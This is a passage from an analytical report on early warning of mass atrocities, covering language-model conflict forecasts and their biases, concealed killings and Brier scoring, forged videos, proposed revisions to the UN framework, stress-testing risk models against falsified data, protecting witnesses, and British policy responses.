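| Llama 3.3 | Country, dates and recent events | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | Country, dates and recent events | 0.17 |

The models' predictions seem to have depended on each country's reputation. For the seven countries with the least English-language news per conflict event, Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases. For the four countries with the most, GPT-4o predicted no rises in 120 cases and missed all five that occurred. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per recorded event, compared with 64 for Israel.

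The comparison favours the regression because it used death counts from just before the forecast period, while the language models saw event counts at most. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) found that retrieved data improved some measures, including estimates of deaths, so the poor result with extra information may not hold generally. Neither study tests a 2026 forecaster that can search the news, and both cover conflict as a whole rather than mass killing.

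### Why hidden killings are different

Even a forecaster that beats every person on Metaculus could give poor warnings of hidden killings. Tournament questions need answers that anyone can check, such as how many cars Tesla delivered in a quarter. If a massacre stays secret, a question about whether it happened will resolve as "no".

This rewards the wrong forecast. Say there is a 20 percent chance that a government will kill the people of a certain village this year, and a 30 percent chance that outsiders will find out if it does. The question then has a 6 percent chance of resolving as "yes". A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better:

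Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the true danger, 20 percent, can expect a score of 0.06 × 0.8² + 0.94 × 0.2², or 0.076. One who gives 6 percent, the chance that the outcome is recorded as yes, can expect 0.056. The second forecaster will look better, although the first is right about the danger to the village.

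The better an AI system learned from resolved questions, the more closely its forecasts would track what gets reported. Adding more bots would not help if they all read the same news. Language models may still find connections in public reports that people miss, such as between troop movements in one local paper and a cancelled train service in another, but only if some trace of the preparations is public.

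### Models in place of country experts

A monitoring group might also ask a model to score a country's institutions, which would be much cheaper than surveying specialists. Denney and DiGiuseppe tried this with 53 V-Dem indicators for 171 countries in 2023, giving the models each country's name but no documents. GPT-6 Luna's scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with V-Dem's, and the best model's had 0.68.

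V-Dem had published these scores before the companies trained the models, so the models may partly have memorised them. All of them did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year. This is a serious weakness for early warning, because a model that rates a country on its old reputation will understate the risk when a fairly safe country deteriorates and overstate it when a dangerous one improves.

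State propaganda can also affect models' answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers in different languages and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, since these languages differ in many other ways, so the researchers looked more closely at China and found state-produced news in Chinese-language training data. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, they accept that none of their studies proves the claim alone, but argue that together they make a strong case.

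The effect gives a government some influence over a foreign company's model without any access to it. If analysts used such a model to judge repression, it would probably tend to understate it in the most censored countries. But the study concerns models' answers about governments, and a model that reads a specific report of a killing may be less affected. An easy check would be to ask the same question in several languages, although similar answers would not rule out a bias that all the languages share.

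### Slanted words, forged videos and false denials

Adding a few words to an event description may be enough to mislead an automated system. Muki and Owolabi added phrases to event descriptions and recorded how often the models changed their labels. For Nigeria, "unprovoked" changed 21 percent of labels and "using excessive force" changed 19 percent, compared with 4 percent for neutral edits. Some of these changes may be justified, because an unprovoked attack is a different event from a clash. But they show that whoever writes the first account of an event can influence how it is counted. The two models trained on African conflict data changed their labels much less often.

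Forged videos can lead monitors to report a massacre that never happened or to miss a real one. Once monitors have fallen for a fake, officials can more plausibly dismiss a real massacre as fake. Governments can make false denials without AI, as China did when it called the leaked Xinjiang files fabricated. But AI makes such denials more believable because people now know that convincing forgeries are easy to make. A government may be able to keep a killing out of the Early Warning Project's record just by creating doubt about it.

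Software that detects forgeries can also cast doubt on genuine videos. A detector might catch 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flag 5 percent of genuine videos. If 1,000 videos came out of a region during a blackout and 50 were fake, it would flag 45 fakes and about 48 genuine videos. Monitors who deleted everything it flagged would lose slightly more genuine videos than fakes and still have five fakes. They would do better to use the flags to decide which videos to check first.

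Provenance tools show where a file came from. A camera or phone adds a cryptographic signature when it records, and anyone can later use it to check whether the file has changed. A valid signature is good evidence against tampering, but it cannot show that a caption is true or that the scene was not staged. Many witnesses do not have a device that signs its recordings, and some who do may switch the feature off for fear that the signature will identify them. A missing signature is therefore not a sign of forgery, though a government could present it as one.

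Investigators still have to check unsigned material by comparing landmarks, shadows, weather and witness accounts. This can expose a false caption as well as a fake image, but it takes time. Weeks after the killings in Iran, HRANA still had far more cases under investigation than confirmed deaths, and a forger can add to such a backlog much faster than investigators can clear it.

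## Proposals for adapting monitoring

Investigators can check a doubtful video by examining the landscape it shows, and most other warning signals can be checked in some comparable way. The right check depends on how covert repression affects the signal.

| Signal | Effect of covert repression | Possible replacement or check |
|---|---|---|
| Population, infant mortality | Leaves mostly intact | Household surveys run with outside bodies |
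| Political killings | Suppresses | Lists of the dead from groups that do not share sources |
| Battle deaths | Suppresses, or distorts by counting civilians as fighters | Burial records, satellite images of destruction |
| Protests | Suppresses, by preventing them | Arrests of organisers, blocked journeys |
| Detention, disappearances | Suppresses | Families' lists, leaked registers, images of new compounds |
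| Expert scores for civil liberties | Strengthens if experts notice, otherwise distorts | Simple counts, such as journalists in jail |
| Hate propaganda, recruitment | May suppress, if software replaces informers and militias | Arrests that single out one group |
| Opinion on social media | Distorts | Interviews with people who have left |
| Photos and videos | Distorts, through forgeries and false denials | Landmarks, shadows, independent witnesses |
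| Communications blackouts | Strengthens | Timing, compared with protests and wars |
| Surveillance contracts | Strengthens, until tenders become secret | Company records, export records, leaks |

AI matters most for protests, propaganda, forged images and surveillance contracts. Governments have long produced the other effects by older means.

### Technology in the UN framework

The least disruptive proposal is to update the checklist that UN analysts already use, the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes. It lists 14 risk factors, each with its own indicators. Eight apply to all atrocity crimes, and the other six each apply to only one type. UN investigators have applied the framework to Burundi and Myanmar. The Stimson Center's *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2022), by D'Alessandra and Gildea, examines six of the 14 risk factors and recommends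 revising all six.

Risk factor 5 concerns a perpetrator's capacity to commit atrocities. It covers personnel, weapons, training and money, but D'Alessandra and Gildea found no mention of the ability to track and target victims. They suggest that analysts watch investment in surveillance systems. In a later Just Security article, they place companies that share user data under an existing indicator on businesses that sustain perpetrators. They also propose a new indicator for places where people need a technology to obtain goods and services but no law protects their data.

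Risk factor 7, which concerns preparations and enabling circumstances, includes strict control of communication channels as an indicator. D'Alessandra and Gildea would extend this indicator to channels kept open for surveillance. Another indicator is a stronger security apparatus. Since many states use AI surveillance lawfully, D'Alessandra and Gildea want analysts to ask what safeguards exist. They consider missing or dismantled regulation at least as strong a warning sign as the technology itself.

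D'Alessandra and Gildea warn against "tech fetishism", by which they mean overhauling the principles of atrocity prevention for the sake of novelty. Technology is unlikely to change the core motives for atrocities, such as ideology and old grievances, and small changes to existing indicators are often enough.

These revisions would require few resources, but the case for them consists of examples. D'Alessandra and Gildea did not test whether analysts with a revised checklist would have given better warnings. They also point out that the framework does not explain how to measure its indicators, and a longer list would make this problem worse unless the UN provided that guidance.

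### Forecasting detention as well as killing

A better checklist would not change what the statistical models forecast, and those forecasts would still not have covered internment in Xinjiang. In *Atrocities do not begin with killing*, the lawyer Helena Kennedy, who chairs a panel of lawyers, parliamentarians and policy advisers, similarly argues that British risk assessments are too closely tied to the analysis of armed conflict. Atrocities can also happen in peacetime, through incarceration, forced labour or surveillance. The Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes' *The Atrocity Crimes Review* (2026) describes atrocity crimes as increasingly common in countries without armed conflict.

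Forecasters could predict mass detention and disappearance separately from mass killing. They could, for example, define the onset of mass detention as 10,000 members of one group held without trial within 12 months. Xinjiang would have met that threshold in a single week of June 2017, when officials sent 15,683 people to camps. Forecasts would then still cover a government that switched from massacre to detention.

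Forecasting mass killing and mass internment separately would probably work better than combining them, because their causes may differ. Countries with high infant mortality have a higher risk of mass killing, but interning a large population takes money and organised officials, which poor states often lack. In a model that pooled the two outcomes, infant mortality might appear to predict neither.

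Adding secret detention to the forecasts would be difficult because the Early Warning Project needs sources that go back to at least 1960, and secret detention leaves fewer traces than a massacre. Forecasting a broader set of outcomes would also produce more flags. In the collection by Zapata and colleagues, Hegre warns that a threshold as low as 25 deaths a year would bring in relatively quiet countries such as Algeria, and the system might no longer distinguish small crises from disasters. Hegre proposes forecasting the number of deaths instead. The same method would suit detention, since forecasts of 500 and 50,000 detainees would show the difference in scale.

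### Censorship, contracts and missing data as signals

Governments usually announce emergency rule and cannot easily hide a ban on a newspaper, so a forecasting model could use such acts as monthly inputs. *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) tried this with a database called Machine Learning for Peace. Its software processes more than 120 million news articles from over 60 countries and counts events of 20 kinds, including arrests, censorship and declarations of martial law.

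The first forecasts were for the onset of armed conflict, meaning at least 25 battle deaths. A conventional test on the second half of 2023 gave a perfect AUROC of 1, but only one conflict began in that period, in Mali. A second test repeatedly trained the model on earlier months and tested it on later ones. This test included more than 60 onsets, and the AUROC fell to 0.68 for forecasts three months ahead and 0.61 for six months, not far above chance.

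The model was much better at predicting new high-level travel warnings from the US State Department, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Four of the ten most important inputs at three months were measures of martial law, and two of the ten at six months were measures of censorship. But martial law may prompt a travel warning directly, without predicting any later violence.

The paper is an unfinished draft. Soltani and colleagues do not rank the inputs for conflict onset or report how well their forecasts perform without the new data, so they have not shown that data on censorship or martial law improves forecasts of conflict. Neither of the outcomes they forecast is mass killing. Their inputs also come mostly from national news outlets, so severe censorship could reduce the number of reports about censorship.

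Missing data can be an input as well. If x is the value of an indicator and m is 1 when that value is missing and 0 otherwise, analysts can replace βx in a regression with

β(1 − m)x + γm

The coefficient γ then measures how risky countries with missing data have been in the past. Three of the 33 onsets in the Early Warning Project's 2020 backtest had no estimate, which is weak evidence that missing data is linked to danger. Even if the two were unrelated, at least three onsets would fall in the gaps about one time in nine.

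For each gap in the data, analysts would also have to record whether a donor, a war or the country's own government had ended the collection. Many countries have lost household surveys since 2025 because the United States stopped paying for them, and a model that treated all gaps alike could raise those countries' estimated risk as a result.

Blackouts are similarly ambiguous. Of Iran's three recent shutdowns, two coincided with wars and one with a massacre, so it is better to treat a blackout as a reason to investigate than as a reason to raise an alarm.

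Surveillance contracts can give more notice. A Chinese state-owned company announced its system for predicting terrorism in March 2016, more than a year before mass internment in Xinjiang was fully under way. But many governments buy surveillance systems. Suppose that 75 percent of governments that go on to mass killing buy one beforehand, as do 50 percent of other governments. A purchase would then raise a 1.4 percent risk of mass killing to only 2.1 percent. A contract for software that sorts people by ethnicity would be rarer and probably more informative. Governments can also stop publishing tenders once they know analysts read them.

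### Stating the chance of detection

The Early Warning Project could publish a detection probability beside each risk estimate. For example, two countries might both have a 3 percent risk, but outsiders might have a 90 percent chance of learning about a mass killing within three months in the first country and a 30 percent chance in the second. A lack of reports from the second country would be much less reassuring, so investigators should look there first when deciding whom to interview and which satellite images to buy.

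An estimate of the share of deaths that outsiders usually document would also help users interpret forecasts. Hegre proposes forecasting the deaths that outsiders can document. If a model forecasts 200 such deaths in a place where outsiders usually document between 20 and 50 percent, the true number would be between 400 and 1,000.

The detection probability is hard to estimate because past cases include only detected killings. Analysts could instead track the share of ordinary events that get reported. Suppose satellites detect 40 large fires in a province in the year before a crackdown and 40 in the year after. If news reports mention 30 of the earlier fires and five of the later ones, reporting has dropped by more than 80 percent. A government may allow news about fires but not about massacres, so this method would give only a rough range for the detection probability.

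A second number could also weaken a warning. Chiara De Franco, who studied seven conflicts that involved mass atrocities, writes in the collection by Zapata and colleagues that persuasive warnings are clear and specific. An official who wants to wait could use a wide range as a reason. For ministers, a plain sentence such as "we would probably not have heard" may work better than a percentage.

### A stress test for risk models

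The most direct way to measure the threat from concealment would be to corrupt a model's data as a secretive government might, then count the onsets that the model no longer catches. A test of the Early Warning Project's model could have four steps.

1. Run the backtest with the recorded data. In 2020, the top 30 included 21 of 33 onsets.
2. Remove the vulnerable inputs from every country, re-estimate the model and rank the countries again. The vulnerable inputs are the expert scores, battle deaths and the project's record of mass killings. Removing each group separately would show which matters most. Removing all of them would leave only demographic and economic statistics and public facts.
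3. Restore the inputs and falsify them in one country at a time, without re-estimating the model. For example, set political killings to zero and cut battle deaths by 90 percent.
4. Delete some known onsets from the training data, as if they had stayed secret. Re-estimate the model and score it against the full list.

At each step, the result is

onsets lost = onsets in the top 30 with recorded data − onsets in the top 30 with corrupted data

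A model might pass the second step, removal, but fail the third, falsification. When an input disappears for every country, the regression can shift its weight to related inputs, so the model may lose little accuracy. It can't make that adjustment when one government falsifies its own record, because the coefficients come from countries where the input was mostly accurate.

A rough calculation suggests that falsification could remove every country without a mass killing in progress from the project's high-risk group. If concealment lowered a country's log-odds by 0.7, any estimate below 7.7 percent would fall under the project's 4 percent benchmark for high risk, and the highest estimate among those countries in the 2025–26 list was India's 7.5 percent. The calculation overstates the danger for countries whose vulnerable inputs are already at their safest values, since hiding more would not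 lower their estimates.

The Early Warning Project's published backtest does not include a stress test, and Soltani and colleagues did not run one either. Outside researchers could do much of the third step now, because the project publishes its coefficients and its online tool lets users change a country's inputs.

The results would depend on the testers' guesses about what governments can hide. They would also be based on few onsets, mostly from before AI surveillance, so a difference of one or two onsets would mean little. Publishing the results might show governments which facts are most worth hiding, though the public coefficients already reveal much of this.

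### Combining sources without too many false alarms

Combining sources that fail for different reasons, such as satellite images, phone calls and refugees' accounts, makes mass killings harder to hide. It can also cause more false alarms, depending on how many sources must agree. Suppose that each of three independent sources detects 60 percent of mass killings and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of countries without a mass killing. The table shows the average results for 160 countries, two of which have a mass killing.

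| Sources needed for an alarm | Mass killings detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1.9 of 2 | 22.5 |
| At least two | 1.3 of 2 | 1.1 |
| All three | 0.4 of 2 | 0.02 |

Monitors could order further checks when one source raises an alarm and issue a public warning when two sources agree. The drawback of waiting is that people in danger might have wanted to hear about the first alarm.

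False alarms waste time and can also weaken officials' trust in analysts. De Franco argues that this trust affects which warnings officials act on, and advises analysts to build a track record. Even a correct warning can come too early for an official who is already dealing with other crises. In the Stimson Center paper, D'Alessandra and Gildea caution researchers to consider the effects of false positives and to avoid inflaming tensions between groups.

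Victor Okorie, a Nigerian researcher who contributed to the collection by Zapata and colleagues, recommends studying accounts from both potential victims and potential perpetrators. He expects accounts from potential victims alone to produce many false alarms, and accounts from potential perpetrators alone to miss real danger.

### Protecting the people who report

Each new human source is another person a government can punish. In Xinjiang, officials detained a woman over four calls from a foreign number, so a monitor abroad could endanger a witness just by phoning. Researchers inside a country face similar risks. Okorie notes that Nigeria jailed the writer Wole Soyinka during its civil war for opposing the killing of Igbo people. Institutions can also refuse ethical approval for research even when witnesses want to talk.

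Leaving out a witness's name may not be enough to hide their identity. Suppose a report on a town of 2,000 people quotes a nurse, a woman in her thirties. If half the residents are women, one in seven women is in her thirties, and one in 100 women in that age group is a nurse, the description fits only one or two people. When a government has already collected data on residents, AI makes searching it for a match faster. Facial recognition can also identify people in the background of a published video.

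Monitors can publish totals for a whole district, delay publication, and store names separately from testimony. These precautions make reports harder for others to check. They also conflict with the overlap method for estimating unrecorded deaths, which requires researchers to match names across lists.

Groups can match lists without exchanging names by running each name through a formula that turns it into a code. But a government with a population register can run every citizen's name through the same formula and compare the results with the groups' codes. The groups therefore need to add a secret key to the calculation, which protects the names only while the key stays secret.

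Social media data raise the problem on a larger scale. In the same collection, Quscondy Abdulshafi of Freedom House proposes that the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Facebook work together to detect incitement, starting with a few urgent cases. Abdulshafi accepts that privacy concerns could prevent the company from sharing data. A leak could give a government a list of people who had discussed its crimes. The Berkeley Protocol, a guide to investigating with public digital sources, offers some help, but Just Security notes that important gaps remain, especially in governance.

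### From prediction to action in Britain

British officials received more than two dozen briefings on the threat to El Fasher before the massacre there. In a January 2026 debate, a member of the House of Lords cited a whistleblower's allegation that Foreign Office officials had removed a warning of possible genocide from a British risk assessment on Sudan (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If that is true, a better forecast would have faced the same risk of removal.

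In April, the Guardian reported that the Foreign Office had closed its international humanitarian law unit after cuts to its conflict and atrocity prevention teams. The unit had monitored early warning signs, according to the International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute. The news emerged hours after experts at a parliamentary hearing called for a larger atrocity prevention team.

That hearing contributed to the *Atrocity Crimes Review*, published on 13 October 2026. The Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes found that Britain had no coherent framework for turning warnings into timely action, no national strategy, no minister in charge and no clearly identified budget. It recommends:

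- a strategy for the whole government, with transparent funding and reports to Parliament;
- an independent expert body, established by law, to assess risks and advise both government and Parliament;
- a named minister to coordinate prediction, prevention and response;
- stronger mechanisms for turning warning signs into policy.

Kennedy recommends that the government publish its criteria for choosing which countries to assess, set triggers for updating those assessments, and create a reliable route from an embassy or specialist team to senior ministers. Departments should also record how the risks affected their decisions, such as those on arms licences, visas or trade. Kennedy points out that under the Genocide Convention a state has a duty to prevent genocide once it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. A lack of reports from a sealed region may therefore be a poor excuse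 for failing to investigate.

These changes would make it harder to ignore a warning quietly. If an independent body also advised Parliament, officials could not keep a warning from members just by deleting it from an internal document. Recorded decisions would show whether warnings had changed anything. According to a summary by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2026), participants at a meeting on UN human rights bodies wanted to judge those bodies by a similar standard because they found the path from documentation to political action "uneven and uncertain".

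A minister who receives a warning through the proper channel can still decide to do nothing. An expert body could have told Parliament about El Fasher, for example, but could not have supplied peacekeepers. Pramendorfer (2026), in *Written submission for the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes*, calls Britain's internal prevention frameworks commendable but argues that acting on their information is "a political choice - one that is too often deferred".

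The government has not accepted or rejected the recommendations. In a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *Crimes against Humanity*, 2026), the Foreign Office repeated its October statement that it was reviewing the report and would then consider "what further action, if any, may be appropriate".
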